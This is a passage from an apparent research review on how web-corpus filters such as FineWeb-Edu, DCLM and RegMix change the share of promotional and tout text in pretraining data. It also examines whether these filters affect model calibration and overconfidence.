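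| Format | Before filtering | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisation's news, including press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Listicle | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Product pages and ads make up 13.7% of the unfiltered corpus. Adding organisations' news and "about" pages brings the total to 18.8%, so the 15% from HPLT falls between the two figures. The agreement is loose because neither set of categories matches promotional text exactly. For example, "Product Page" includes university course descriptions but excludes product catalogues, which are classified with pages that help visitors navigate a site.

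The first four formats fall from 18.8% to 8.6% under FineWeb-Edu and to 5.1% under DCLM. However, a tout who gives free advice is more likely to do so in a blog post, a tutorial or a list of tips. Those three formats together fall only from 29.6% to 25.7% under FineWeb-Edu, and rise to 34.2% under DCLM. Most blogs and tutorials have nothing to do with touts, but a filter can remove most of the open advertising without reducing the share of the formats in which touts give advice.

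The filters also change the balance of topics. Finance and business falls from 7.5% of tokens to 3.7% under FineWeb-Edu and to 5.9% under DCLM. Games, which includes gambling, falls from 3.0% to 0.6% under FineWeb-Edu but rises to 4.7% under DCLM. Health, which includes wellness and mental health, rises under both and more than doubles under FineWeb-Edu. Developers who start from the same crawl could therefore end up with very different amounts of text on the subjects touts write about.

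If a model imitates the likely source of a text, the relevant measure is the balance of sources within each topic. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, so multiplying their shares gives a rough estimate of how much text combines the two. Product pages about finance and business would be 11.5% of 7.5%, or about 0.9% of the unfiltered corpus. Adding ads, blogs, tutorials and listicles on the same topic gives about 3.2%. Touts probably wrote well under 3.2%, since banks, accountants and hobbyists wrote many of these pages. The estimates would be too low if finance pages are more likely than average to sell something.

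The classifier adds its own error. In a test sample, Llama labeled the format of 79% of pages with at least 75% confidence. On those pages, the classifier's labels matched Llama's 91.8% of the time overall, but only 80.5% of the time for the hardest format. The match rate would presumably be lower on the other 21% of pages, where Llama was less confident.

### How hard a page sells

A page's format doesn't show how much of its content is a sales pitch. In *PROPELLA-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to grade documents on 18 properties, one of which is commercial bias. It has five levels:

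- **None:** the page only informs, like an academic paper or objective journalism.
- **Minimal:** it may mention products but stays balanced, like a fair product review.
- **Moderate:** it mixes promotion with useful information, like many company blogs.
- **Heavy:** it is mainly promotional, like marketing disguised as an article.
- **Pure marketing:** it has no informational value beyond the pitch, like a sales page.

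The criteria for choosing a level are the page's tone, its main purpose, how openly it urges readers to buy, and whether it mentions alternatives or drawbacks. The last criterion is the closest to overclaiming, because a seller can overclaim by leaving out every drawback, even without using boosters.

Idahl and colleagues used the scale to grade 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, a corpus that Nvidia built from Common Crawl and sorted with a group of classifiers. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but even the top tier contained documents that were heavily promotional or pure marketing. A promotional page can be well written and informative, so filtering by a single quality score won't reliably remove it.

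The same problem affects filters that look for educational value. The propella-1 instructions limit a page with heavy advertising or product pitches to a minimal educational score, unless it has a clear instructional structure. A trading course with lessons and exercises would qualify for the exception, whether or not its strategy makes money.

These grades have had only a limited check. Idahl and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, on 3,000 test documents, and they acknowledge that the models could share errors that people would notice. They also hadn't yet trained a language model on data filtered by these grades. Commercial bias varied considerably between the six European languages they compared, so a share measured in English may not hold for German or Finnish.

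### Which sellers get through

Filters also treat sellers differently depending on how they write. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify each site's topic and who ran it. They then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters that developers use to select high-quality or English text.

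One of the filters, a set of rules from DeepMind's language model Gopher, removes pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or lack common words such as "the" and "that". It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, 42% from furniture and jewellery sites and 40% from online stores, but only 20% from sites about financial services for clients. Among individuals, it removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages, compared with 17% for executive coaches and 16% for hypnotherapists.

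Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the worst-affected topics and found that the pages often listed product names or specifications. Coaches and financial advisers have no catalogue to list, so they sell in sentences, which is probably why more of their pages pass. Many of them are honest professionals, so these figures don't show how much tout text survives. But touts also sell in prose, so the Gopher rules probably remove online shops more often than pages of betting tips.

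Other filters select different pages. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt a classifier like the one used for GPT-3, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and articles linked from Reddit. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages cut 24% of estate agents' pages and 16% of those from insurance and care sites. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia removed 16% of pages from digital marketing sites. This kind of filter removes more pages from sellers who write ordinary prose, though it still keeps most of them.

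Even a filter that only checks whether a page is in English can change which kinds of pages a corpus contains. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that scored highest on the language detector CLD3, they kept 23% of the pages by psychics, whose predictions are largely unchecked. Developers use much looser cutoffs in practice, and they apply several filters in a row, whereas the study tested each one separately.

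### Why no category isolates tout text

None of these labelling schemes has a category for tout text. By their written definitions, a page selling a trading guru's course is persuasion in HPLT, a product page in Wettig and colleagues' format list, and pure marketing on propella-1's commercial bias scale. A free lesson on reading price charts from the same website is more likely to count as how-to in HPLT and as a tutorial in the format list. A post predicting that a share will double by Christmas looks like opinion or a personal blog, and its commercial bias might be only moderate if it doesn't link to the course.

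Betting tips are just as scattered across categories. Wettig and colleagues put gambling in the same topic as video games and board games, but a classifier could reasonably file a match preview under sport. A tipster's preview that guarantees a win could then have the same topic and format as a careful analyst's preview that doesn't.

More detailed categories would help only up to a point, because tout text is defined partly by whether anyone has checked its predictions, which depends on what happened after publication. The classifiers use only the text and sometimes the web address, so they can recognise a sales pitch but can't compare its predictions with the results.

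Existing data allow a closer approximation. Idahl and colleagues released grades for more than three billion documents, including about 156 million from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Their business-sector labels include financial services and "gambling and betting", which covers sportsbooks and affiliate content. Counting the documents in those two sectors with heavy or purely marketing bias would give a first estimate of the amount of tout text in a filtered corpus. The count would miss touts who don't visibly sell anything, and it would include accurate advertisements by banks and bookmakers.

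### How accurate touts are

The imitation argument also depends on touts being less reliable than they sound. The evidence on this is thin and comes mainly from studies of "finfluencers", people who post about investing on social media. According to *UK Finfluencers* (2025), Gerritsen and de Regt found that the stocks and cryptocurrencies finfluencers recommended often had negative returns afterwards. Another study it describes found that only top influencers' posts with extreme sentiment could move returns, and only briefly. A strongly worded pick could therefore look right at first because followers bought the stock.

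A loss after a recommendation doesn't by itself show that the advice was bad, since most investments lose money when the whole market falls. A stronger test would compare each pick with similar investments over the same period. To measure overclaiming, researchers would also need to record how confident each post sounded and check whether the picks in confident posts did better. The finding by Gerritsen and de Regt supports the view that following finfluencers is risky, but it doesn't measure the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. That gap could be larger or smaller for tipsters, self-help writers and sellers of trading courses.

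A published track record wouldn't be enough to show that a tipster can predict games. Suppose 1,024 tipsters each toss a coin to pick the winner of ten evenly matched games. On average, one of them gets all ten right and can truthfully advertise a perfect record. If the others delete their old picks, a language model trained on a web crawl will be trained mostly on evidence that tipsters win.

### Hedges and boosters in corpora

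Counting words avoids the problem of categories but has its own difficulties. The best-known count, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public training corpus. People asking questions on these question-and-answer sites used expressions of certainty 280 times per million words, while people answering used them 104 times per million and hedged more often.

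Most of the difference in certainty comes from a single phrase, as the following breakdown of their figures per million words shows.

| Expression | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other expressions of certainty | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |

When "I know" is excluded, questions and answers on these sites express certainty at almost the same rate. People asking for help may often write "I know" to say what they already understand before describing their problem, which is hardly overclaiming. The finding about hedges is more robust, because answers still contain about twice as many as questions when "I think" is excluded.

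The words also don't always express certainty. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of questions containing "I'm sure" and found many like "I'm sure it's a simple error", in which the writer is admitting ignorance. Of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 included a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three claimed complete certainty, so a program that counted every "100%" as a booster would mostly be wrong.

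Zhou and colleagues also tested how these expressions affect a model's accuracy when they appear in its prompt. They followed each trivia question with one of 50 openings for the answer, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after openings that weakened the claim and 40% after openings that strengthened it. On one set, TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

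GPT-3 got 62.5% of the TriviaQA questions right with no added opening. Only "Online says it's" beat that, at 66%, so doubt didn't generally improve its answers, though it usually did less damage than certainty. Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "know" and "realize", did the most harm. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" reduced accuracy to 14%, while many other openings gave a perfect score. The gap between doubt and certainty was smaller in GPT-4, a stronger model, which averaged 82.2% on TriviaQA after hedges and 79.3% after boosters.

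Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were mimicking how people use these words. If "I know" is more common among people who need help, a prompt containing a similar phrase could make the model imitate someone who doesn't have the answer. This fits the idea that models infer who is speaking, and both the word counts and the loss of accuracy depend heavily on verbs like "know". But the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the training data, and it works poorly for "I'm certain", which appears less than once per million words in both questions and answers.

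A smaller experiment in the same paper tested boosters that the model chose itself, rather than ones supplied by someone else. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 about 50 examples in which a phrase like "I'm sure" followed only answers that the model had assigned a probability above 0.5. On new questions, answers with a booster were right 80% of the time and answers without one 79%. When the examples instead had hedges on the less probable answers, GPT-3's hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%. GPT-3's hedges therefore gave some information about accuracy, but its boosters gave almost none. With only 100 test questions, the exact figures are uncertain.

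Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 research papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 old books, and tried to subtract negated phrases. They also counted percentages and found that 100% was exceptionally common in news, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50% appeared much more often in books and Reddit comments than in research papers. Zhou and colleagues found similar peaks at 50%, 95% and 100% in the Pile, although "95%" may often come from scientific confidence intervals and "100%" from phrases like "100% organic".

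Ulmer and colleagues also sampled 10,000 examples from each of four public fine-tuning collections. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. But in every collection except Aya, more than half of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. Their list of markers includes everyday words such as "must", "should" and "will", which often express a duty or a plan instead of confidence. Still, the result means that an excess of boosters in a model's training data doesn't have to come from the web pages used in pretraining.

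Neither study counted promotional pages separately, so their figures can't show whether sales text contains more boosters than news or forum posts. Researchers could find out by counting a list of markers in the pages that HPLT labels as persuasion and in other pages on the same topics. The list would have to go beyond the seven expressions of certainty that Zhou and colleagues counted on Stack Exchange, which don't include "guaranteed" or "never lose". It would still miss product pages that overclaim by describing only the advantages, so researchers would also have to count hedges and mentions of drawbacks.

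## Models trained on one kind of web text at a time

Training a model only on promotional text is one way to find out what it learns from such text, which counts of that text can't show. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the nine main registers in HPLT v2, including informational persuasion (advertisements and commercial sites), opinion, and how-to instructions. They also trained models on news, on descriptions of a person or thing, and on pages that the register classifier had labelled as both instructions and information. For comparison, they trained one more model on a random sample of the whole corpus.

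Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with text repeated if a register had too little. None went through post-training. The researchers tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering science exams, general knowledge, everyday physics, social situations and choosing a sensible ending for a paragraph. Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

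| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and information | 46.5 |
| Whole corpus | 45.7 |
| Description of a person or thing | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | 37.4 |
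| Lyrical | 35.8 |

The persuasion model did better than only two others, the ones trained on machine-translated pages and on lyrics. It beat random guessing by 8 points, compared with 15 for the model trained on everything. Between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens of training, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, while the opinion model's rose by 10.3.

The three weakest models scored below chance on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. This can happen because simple word-matching methods get these questions wrong, so a model that has mainly learned which words occur together may tend to pick wrong options.

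Myntti and colleagues then mixed some of the better registers in equal shares. A mixture of how-to text, descriptions and pages that combine instructions with information scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered web corpus. Adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised the score to 47.5%. Adding narrative text lowered it to 47.2%, and then adding forum discussions lowered it to 46.4%. They trained each mixture only once, so a difference of 0.9 points could be partly due to chance.

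### Why opinion helped and sales copy did not

The model trained on opinion pages scored level with the one trained on how-to instructions and more than five points above the one trained on sales copy. The opinion pages include reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, and hardly anyone checks their claims before publication. This suggests that being confident and unchecked is not enough to make text bad training data.

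The subjects of the benchmarks may explain this better than the tone of the text does. The opinion model did especially well on three tests of reasoning about people and everyday life. The how-to model beat almost all the others on physical reasoning but was among the worst on general knowledge. Sales pages mostly describe goods and services, and few of the questions are about those. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks puts lyrics at a disadvantage, and it may do the same to advertisements.

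A developer who followed these results would remove sales copy but keep opinion and instructions, the registers most likely to contain touts' free advice. The effect on overclaiming would depend on the wording of the text, which the study did not measure. Opinion writers use both "I think" and "definitely", so their text could expose a model to hedges as well as boosters.

Training on a single register is also much more extreme than ordinary pretraining, which mixes many registers. The model trained on the whole corpus, which included plenty of persuasion, still beat every model trained on one main register. A closer test of promotional text would compare that model with one trained on the same corpus without the persuasion pages. Myntti and colleagues didn't train such a model, and none of their mixtures added persuasion to other registers.

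### Letting small models choose the mixture

Wettig and colleagues varied the shares of many kinds of text at once. They used a method called RegMix, which uses very small models to predict which mixture will suit a larger one:

1. Train 512 models of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each, giving every model a different random mixture of the 24 page formats.
2. Measure how much probability each model gives to the correct answers on two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).
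3. Fit a regression model that predicts this result from the shares of the formats.
4. Search for the shares with the best predicted result, without raising any format above 6.5 times its natural share.

They repeated the procedure for the 24 topics. To check the regression, they fitted it without 50 of the mixtures and predicted how those would rank. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.9.

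The table shows the percentage of the training text that RegMix assigned to some of the formats. The last two columns each show the percentages when RegMix optimised for only one benchmark.

| Format | Original corpus | Chosen for both | MMLU only | HellaSwag only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
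| Personal blog | 22.9 | 19.7 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 20.2 |
| Listicle | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 1.9 |

RegMix cut product pages by about half and removed ads. Openly promotional formats, including organisations' news and "about" pages, fell from 18.8% to 6.8% of the text. Blogs, tutorials and listicles, where people promoting something are more likely to give advice, rose from 29.6% to 45.7%. Nearly all of that increase came from tutorials, most of which are probably harmless, since the category includes recipes, DIY instructions and school lessons.

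The chosen mixture also depends heavily on the target benchmark. When the target was HellaSwag alone, some ads stayed in and the share of blogs rose by more than a third. User reviews disappeared from the mixture chosen for both benchmarks, although they belong to the opinion register that helped in the experiment by Myntti and colleagues. Reviews made up under 2% of the corpus, so the experiments with small models provided little evidence about them. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models.

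Wettig and colleagues tested the chosen mixtures by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 51.6% with the original mix, 53.4% with the chosen mix of formats, 53.7% with the chosen mix of topics and 54.6% with both. These scores aren't comparable with those of Myntti and colleagues, because Wettig and colleagues showed the models five solved examples before each question.

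The mixture also improved results when combined with a quality filter. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu alone gave 54.2%. Setting the share of each kind of page first, then using FineWeb-Edu to pick the best pages of each kind, gave 56.2%. Much of the improvement was on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu alone had done slightly worse than no filter.

We can't tell how much of these gains came from removing promotional pages, because the mixture with ads removed also contained six times as much academic writing, and either change could have raised accuracy.

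### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of English web text. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 70B first scored 460,000 pages for their educational value in primary and middle school. The prompt told it to add up to five points, one for each of these criteria:

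1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements or promotional material.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material.
3. It is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula, like a basic tutorial.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter, with substantial content and little that is irrelevant.
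5. It is outstanding for teaching, with detailed reasoning and an easy style.

Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to reproduce these scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. It kept only the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A cutoff of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb. The filter increased the shares of education and history and reduced those of business and finance, entertainment, and travel and property.

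None of the five criteria covers whether the page is true, gives evidence or admits doubt. Suppose a page explains compound interest clearly, sets some exercises and then promises readers 10% a month if they follow the writer's system. It could earn three or four points for the lesson, and the prompt has no instruction to deduct any for the promise. A short, honest market report whose writer admits that nobody knows where prices are going might earn none, because it teaches nothing on the school curriculum.

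The filter does raise accuracy. In models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, it raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on the ARC science questions from 46% to 57%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) later had a language model grade pages with the same prompt, and used the grades in a new filter that improved results on eight benchmarks compared with a random sample of web text.

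Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit seems to come from changing the mix of topics and formats in the training data. Wettig and colleagues copied that mix but picked pages at random within each category. The resulting model scored 53.8%, recovering 84% of the filter's gain over the original corpus. The same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain from DCLM, the other quality filter they studied. A filter that works mainly by topic and format is unlikely to favor an analyst's match preview over a tipster's.

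*The FineWeb Datasets* also reports perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better and comes closer to measuring imitation than benchmark accuracy does. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, the FineWeb-Edu model had 23% higher perplexity on C4, a general web corpus, 25% higher on a sample of Reddit, and 32% higher on a forum of pick-up artists, who trade unchecked advice about seducing women. On academic papers, its perplexity was 16% lower. The filter therefore made the model worse at predicting at least one kind of dubious advice, but also at predicting informal web text in general. The figures don't show whether the difference came from boosters, slang or subject matter.

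One experiment from the construction of FineWeb concerns advertising more directly. Hugging Face had removed duplicate pages across all its web crawls, which left only about a tenth of a crawl from 2013. A model trained on the remaining pages did worse than one trained on pages removed from the same crawl. When the researchers looked at the remaining pages, they found more ads, but also more incoherent lists of keywords and more badly formatted text, any of which could have lowered the model's score.

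### Removing lines instead of pages

An otherwise useful page can contain a few lines of sales copy, and a filter that works on whole pages has to keep or discard all of it. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, filtered individual lines. They had GPT-4o mini read 20,000 documents from FineWeb and mark each line as clean or label what was wrong with it. After they grouped the labels, 86.2% of the 328,472 lines counted as clean and 2.2% as promotional or spam. The rest included formatting errors, references, contact details and legal notices. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the labels fairly well.

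The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise clean lines and applied it to 10 billion tokens. They made one version of the text without the worst 8% and another without the worst 25%. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on each version and on the original. On average over five runs, models trained on either filtered version needed 32% less training time to reach the best HellaSwag score of models trained on the original.

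This is weak evidence about promotional text because promotional lines were only about a sixth of the lines labelled low quality, and the classifier removed all types of low-quality line together. Henriksson and colleagues also didn't compare their filter with removing lines at random, a comparison they list as future work.

The classifier mostly finds clutter. Its lowest-scoring lines included a patent number, a list of tags and a press release heading. One of the highest-scoring lines was a shopper's remark about liking the look of a shirt and wanting to wear it. The researchers defined high-quality text as continuous English written by people, whether or not it is accurate or balanced, so a fluent sentence promising a Northfield win could easily pass as clean.

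Researchers could instead filter on promotion alone, using the commercial-bias grades that Idahl and colleagues released. They would train one model on pages with little commercial bias and another on the unfiltered pages, with the same topics and number of tokens in each set. They would also need to measure the models' confidence, since accuracy alone would not show whether a model overclaims.

### Large models that do well without filters

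The benefit of filtering may shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, ranging from a light filter that kept half of the text to a strict one that kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts new text, on three collections of web and educational writing.

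The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with none. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on unfiltered text. Some of the 330-million-parameter models even improved when the researchers added pages with their words shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately, so it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text.

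Filtering still helps when computing power is limited. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that training on unfiltered text would beat training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of cleaning rules, only at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

They also make an important exception for false text that looks just like good text. A model can't learn to recognise such text and keep it separate, as it can with scrambled words. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach it the wrong capital. Mohri and colleagues argue that this kind of text is rare in Common Crawl. For exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, they searched for pages containing the same keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer.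 Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one.

That result may not apply to text written by betting touts. Many people write about astronomy because they know it, and most of them agree on the facts. But nobody knows who will win next Saturday's match, and touts may write most of the previews. Even a very large model can separate touts' previews from analysts' only if the text gives some clue to who wrote it.

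### Higher accuracy with the same overconfidence

All these studies measured how well models answer multiple-choice questions or predict text, and none measured hedging or calibration. A model gets a point on a multiple-choice benchmark when it scores the correct option highest, whether it gives that option a probability of 30% or 99%. The results therefore can't show whether a filter made a model less overconfident.

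An invented example shows how accuracy and calibration can change separately. Suppose a model answers 80 science questions and predicts the winners of 20 football games between evenly matched teams. A filter then replaces some product pages in the training data with textbooks. The model gets better at science, but its football predictions stay at 50% accuracy because the teams are evenly matched. The table shows three cases in which the filter raises accuracy by the same amount. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), calculated with the science answers in one bin and the football predictions in another.

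| Model | Science: right | Science: confidence | Football: right | Football: confidence | All: right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60% | 70% | 50% | 90% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Filtered, case A | 75% | 85% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Filtered, case B | 75% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Filtered, case C | 75% | 78% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.10 |

In case A, confidence on the science questions rises by the same amount as accuracy, so the model is as overconfident as before. In case B, the model picks up the flat, certain tone of the textbooks, and its confidence rises faster than its accuracy. In case C, confidence rises more slowly than accuracy, and calibration improves. Measured accuracy on a benchmark would rise by the same 12 points in all three cases.

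The football predictions are just as overconfident after filtering in every case, because the filter removed product pages but left the tipsters' previews in the corpus. Even in case C, where the overall error falls by more than a third, the model still states 90% confidence in match predictions that are right about half the time.

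## Calibration in models trained on nine data mixtures

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) recorded both confidence and accuracy for models pretrained on different web corpora. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources such as Wikipedia, research papers and books. The web text came from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, and each of these went into three mixtures with the following percentages.

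| Mixture | Web text | Code | Curated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Balanced | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Code-heavy | 25 | 45 | 30 |

RefinedWeb is the least filtered of the three. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl and was cleaned with only simple rules.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same collection of instructions and answers. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks in four groups: commonsense (seven), science (four), language inference (four) and semantic understanding (five). Language inference means deciding whether one statement follows from another. The semantic tasks include judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

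A model's confidence on a benchmark was the probability it gave to its chosen answer, averaged over all questions. This measures internal confidence, not how certain the models would have sounded in prose.

### Alignment between confidence and accuracy

Fan and colleagues measured calibration with what they call performance-confidence alignment. For each group of benchmarks, this is the correlation between a model's accuracy on each benchmark and its average confidence on that benchmark. A score near 1 means the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it does better, and a negative score means it is more confident where it does worse. The table shows the averages over the nine mixtures.

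| Model | Commonsense | Science | Language inference | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million, pretrained | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| 240 million, fine-tuned | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.37 |
| 1 billion, pretrained | −0.12 | 0.81 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | −0.16 | 0.83 | 0.39 | −0.16 |

Fan and colleagues summarise these results as about 0.8 for science, −0.1 for commonsense and −0.2 for semantic tasks. They interpret the negative scores as overconfidence on wrong answers, but the measure can't show that because it compares whole benchmarks. A model could be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones within every commonsense benchmark and still get a negative score for the group.

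The science score may also be high simply because a model only has to be more confident on the easier question sets to score well. The science group includes an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and another set that comes with helpful passages.

The largest difference between web sources was in language inference:

| Model | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million, pretrained | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
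| 240 million, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion, pretrained | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

In the smaller pretrained model, replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points but cut alignment from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger one, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised alignment by 0.16. Taken at face value, the smaller model's result means a filter can make a model both more accurate and worse calibrated.

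### What the correlation misses

A correlation ignores how far confidence is from accuracy. The following invented example shows two models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model A: right | Model A: confidence | Model B: right | Model B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 51% | 52% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | 53% | 50% |

Model A has a perfect alignment of 1 even though it is 30 points overconfident on every benchmark, while Model B has the worst possible alignment, −1, even though its confidence is never more than three points from its accuracy. The fall from 0.68 to −0.12 therefore doesn't show that the FineWeb-Edu models were more overconfident. Average confidence minus accuracy on each benchmark would show whether they were, but the paper's tables give only the correlations.

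A correlation over four benchmarks is also very noisy. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation over four points would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and two such correlations would differ by 0.80 or more 36% of the time. Each figure for a web source combines three mixtures, which would reduce this to about 9% if the mixtures were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they all use the same four benchmarks. The fall of 0.80 is also the largest of 16 differences between FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb across four groups, two model sizes and two stages of training, so chance could easily produce one that large.

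The results for different amounts of code look noisy too. In the larger pretrained model, alignment on language inference was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and 0.26 with 45%. After fine-tuning, the corresponding values were 0.19, 0.71 and 0.06. It is hard to see why 35% code would give the worst result before fine-tuning and the best after.

The accuracy figures for language inference are not much more reliable. One of the four benchmarks has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes its score by 1.8 points. Two of the benchmarks have two possible answers and the other two have three, so guessing would score about 42% on average. After fine-tuning, the larger models averaged between 43.2% and 44.1%. The paper also says that FineWeb-Edu's disadvantage in the larger model weakened but persisted after fine-tuning, yet FineWeb-Edu is 0.9 points ahead of RefinedWeb in the paper's table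 of average scores.

### Whether confidence survives fine-tuning

If pretraining text affects an assistant's confidence, differences between pretrained models should still be visible after fine-tuning. To test this, Fan and colleagues correlated the nine models' confidence before fine-tuning with their confidence after it, separately for each benchmark. The average correlation was about 0.7 for the smaller models and 0.4 for the larger ones (0.68 and 0.39 in the paper's text, 0.66 and 0.41 in a figure caption). For accuracy, the correlation was higher in the larger models, at about 0.6, than in the smaller ones, at about 0.5.

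The weakening was strongest on commonsense benchmarks, where the average correlation for confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40. On a test about social situations, the correlation fell from 0.93 to −0.35. On language inference, it was only about 0.2 at both sizes.

Fan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises confidence more in larger models. But they also report training the larger models on 52 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 12 billion, and they list twice as many fine-tuning steps for the larger models, at half the learning rate. Any of these differences could have affected how much of the original confidence remained after fine-tuning.

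They nevertheless advise developers who want well-calibrated models to prioritize the choice of pretraining data over later corrections. Their main reason is that alignment was high for science and low for commonsense and semantic tasks, both before and after fine-tuning. However, science alignment stayed between 0.68 and 0.85 with every web source, at both model sizes and both stages. If science alignment hardly depends on the data, choosing different data is unlikely to improve it much.

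Fan and colleagues' own results at different model sizes also count against the advice. The effect of FineWeb-Edu on language inference reversed between the two sizes, and confidence carried over less in the larger models. Mixtures with better alignment on language inference before fine-tuning tended to have worse alignment afterwards, with a correlation of about −0.4 at both sizes. Fan and colleagues also warn that good calibration in pretraining may not survive in larger models, and they recommend testing data choices at several sizes. The evidence supports that recommendation much better than it supports relying on pretraining data to fix calibration. The experiment also stopped at fine-tuning on example answers, so it didn't cover the reinforcement learning that often makes calibration worse.

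### Why FineWeb-Edu is a poor stand-in

Replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu removes some promotional text, but also changes the subjects, formats and reading level of the web pages. In this experiment the code data changed too, because the RefinedWeb mixtures used the StarCoder dataset while the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM mixtures used The Stack v2.

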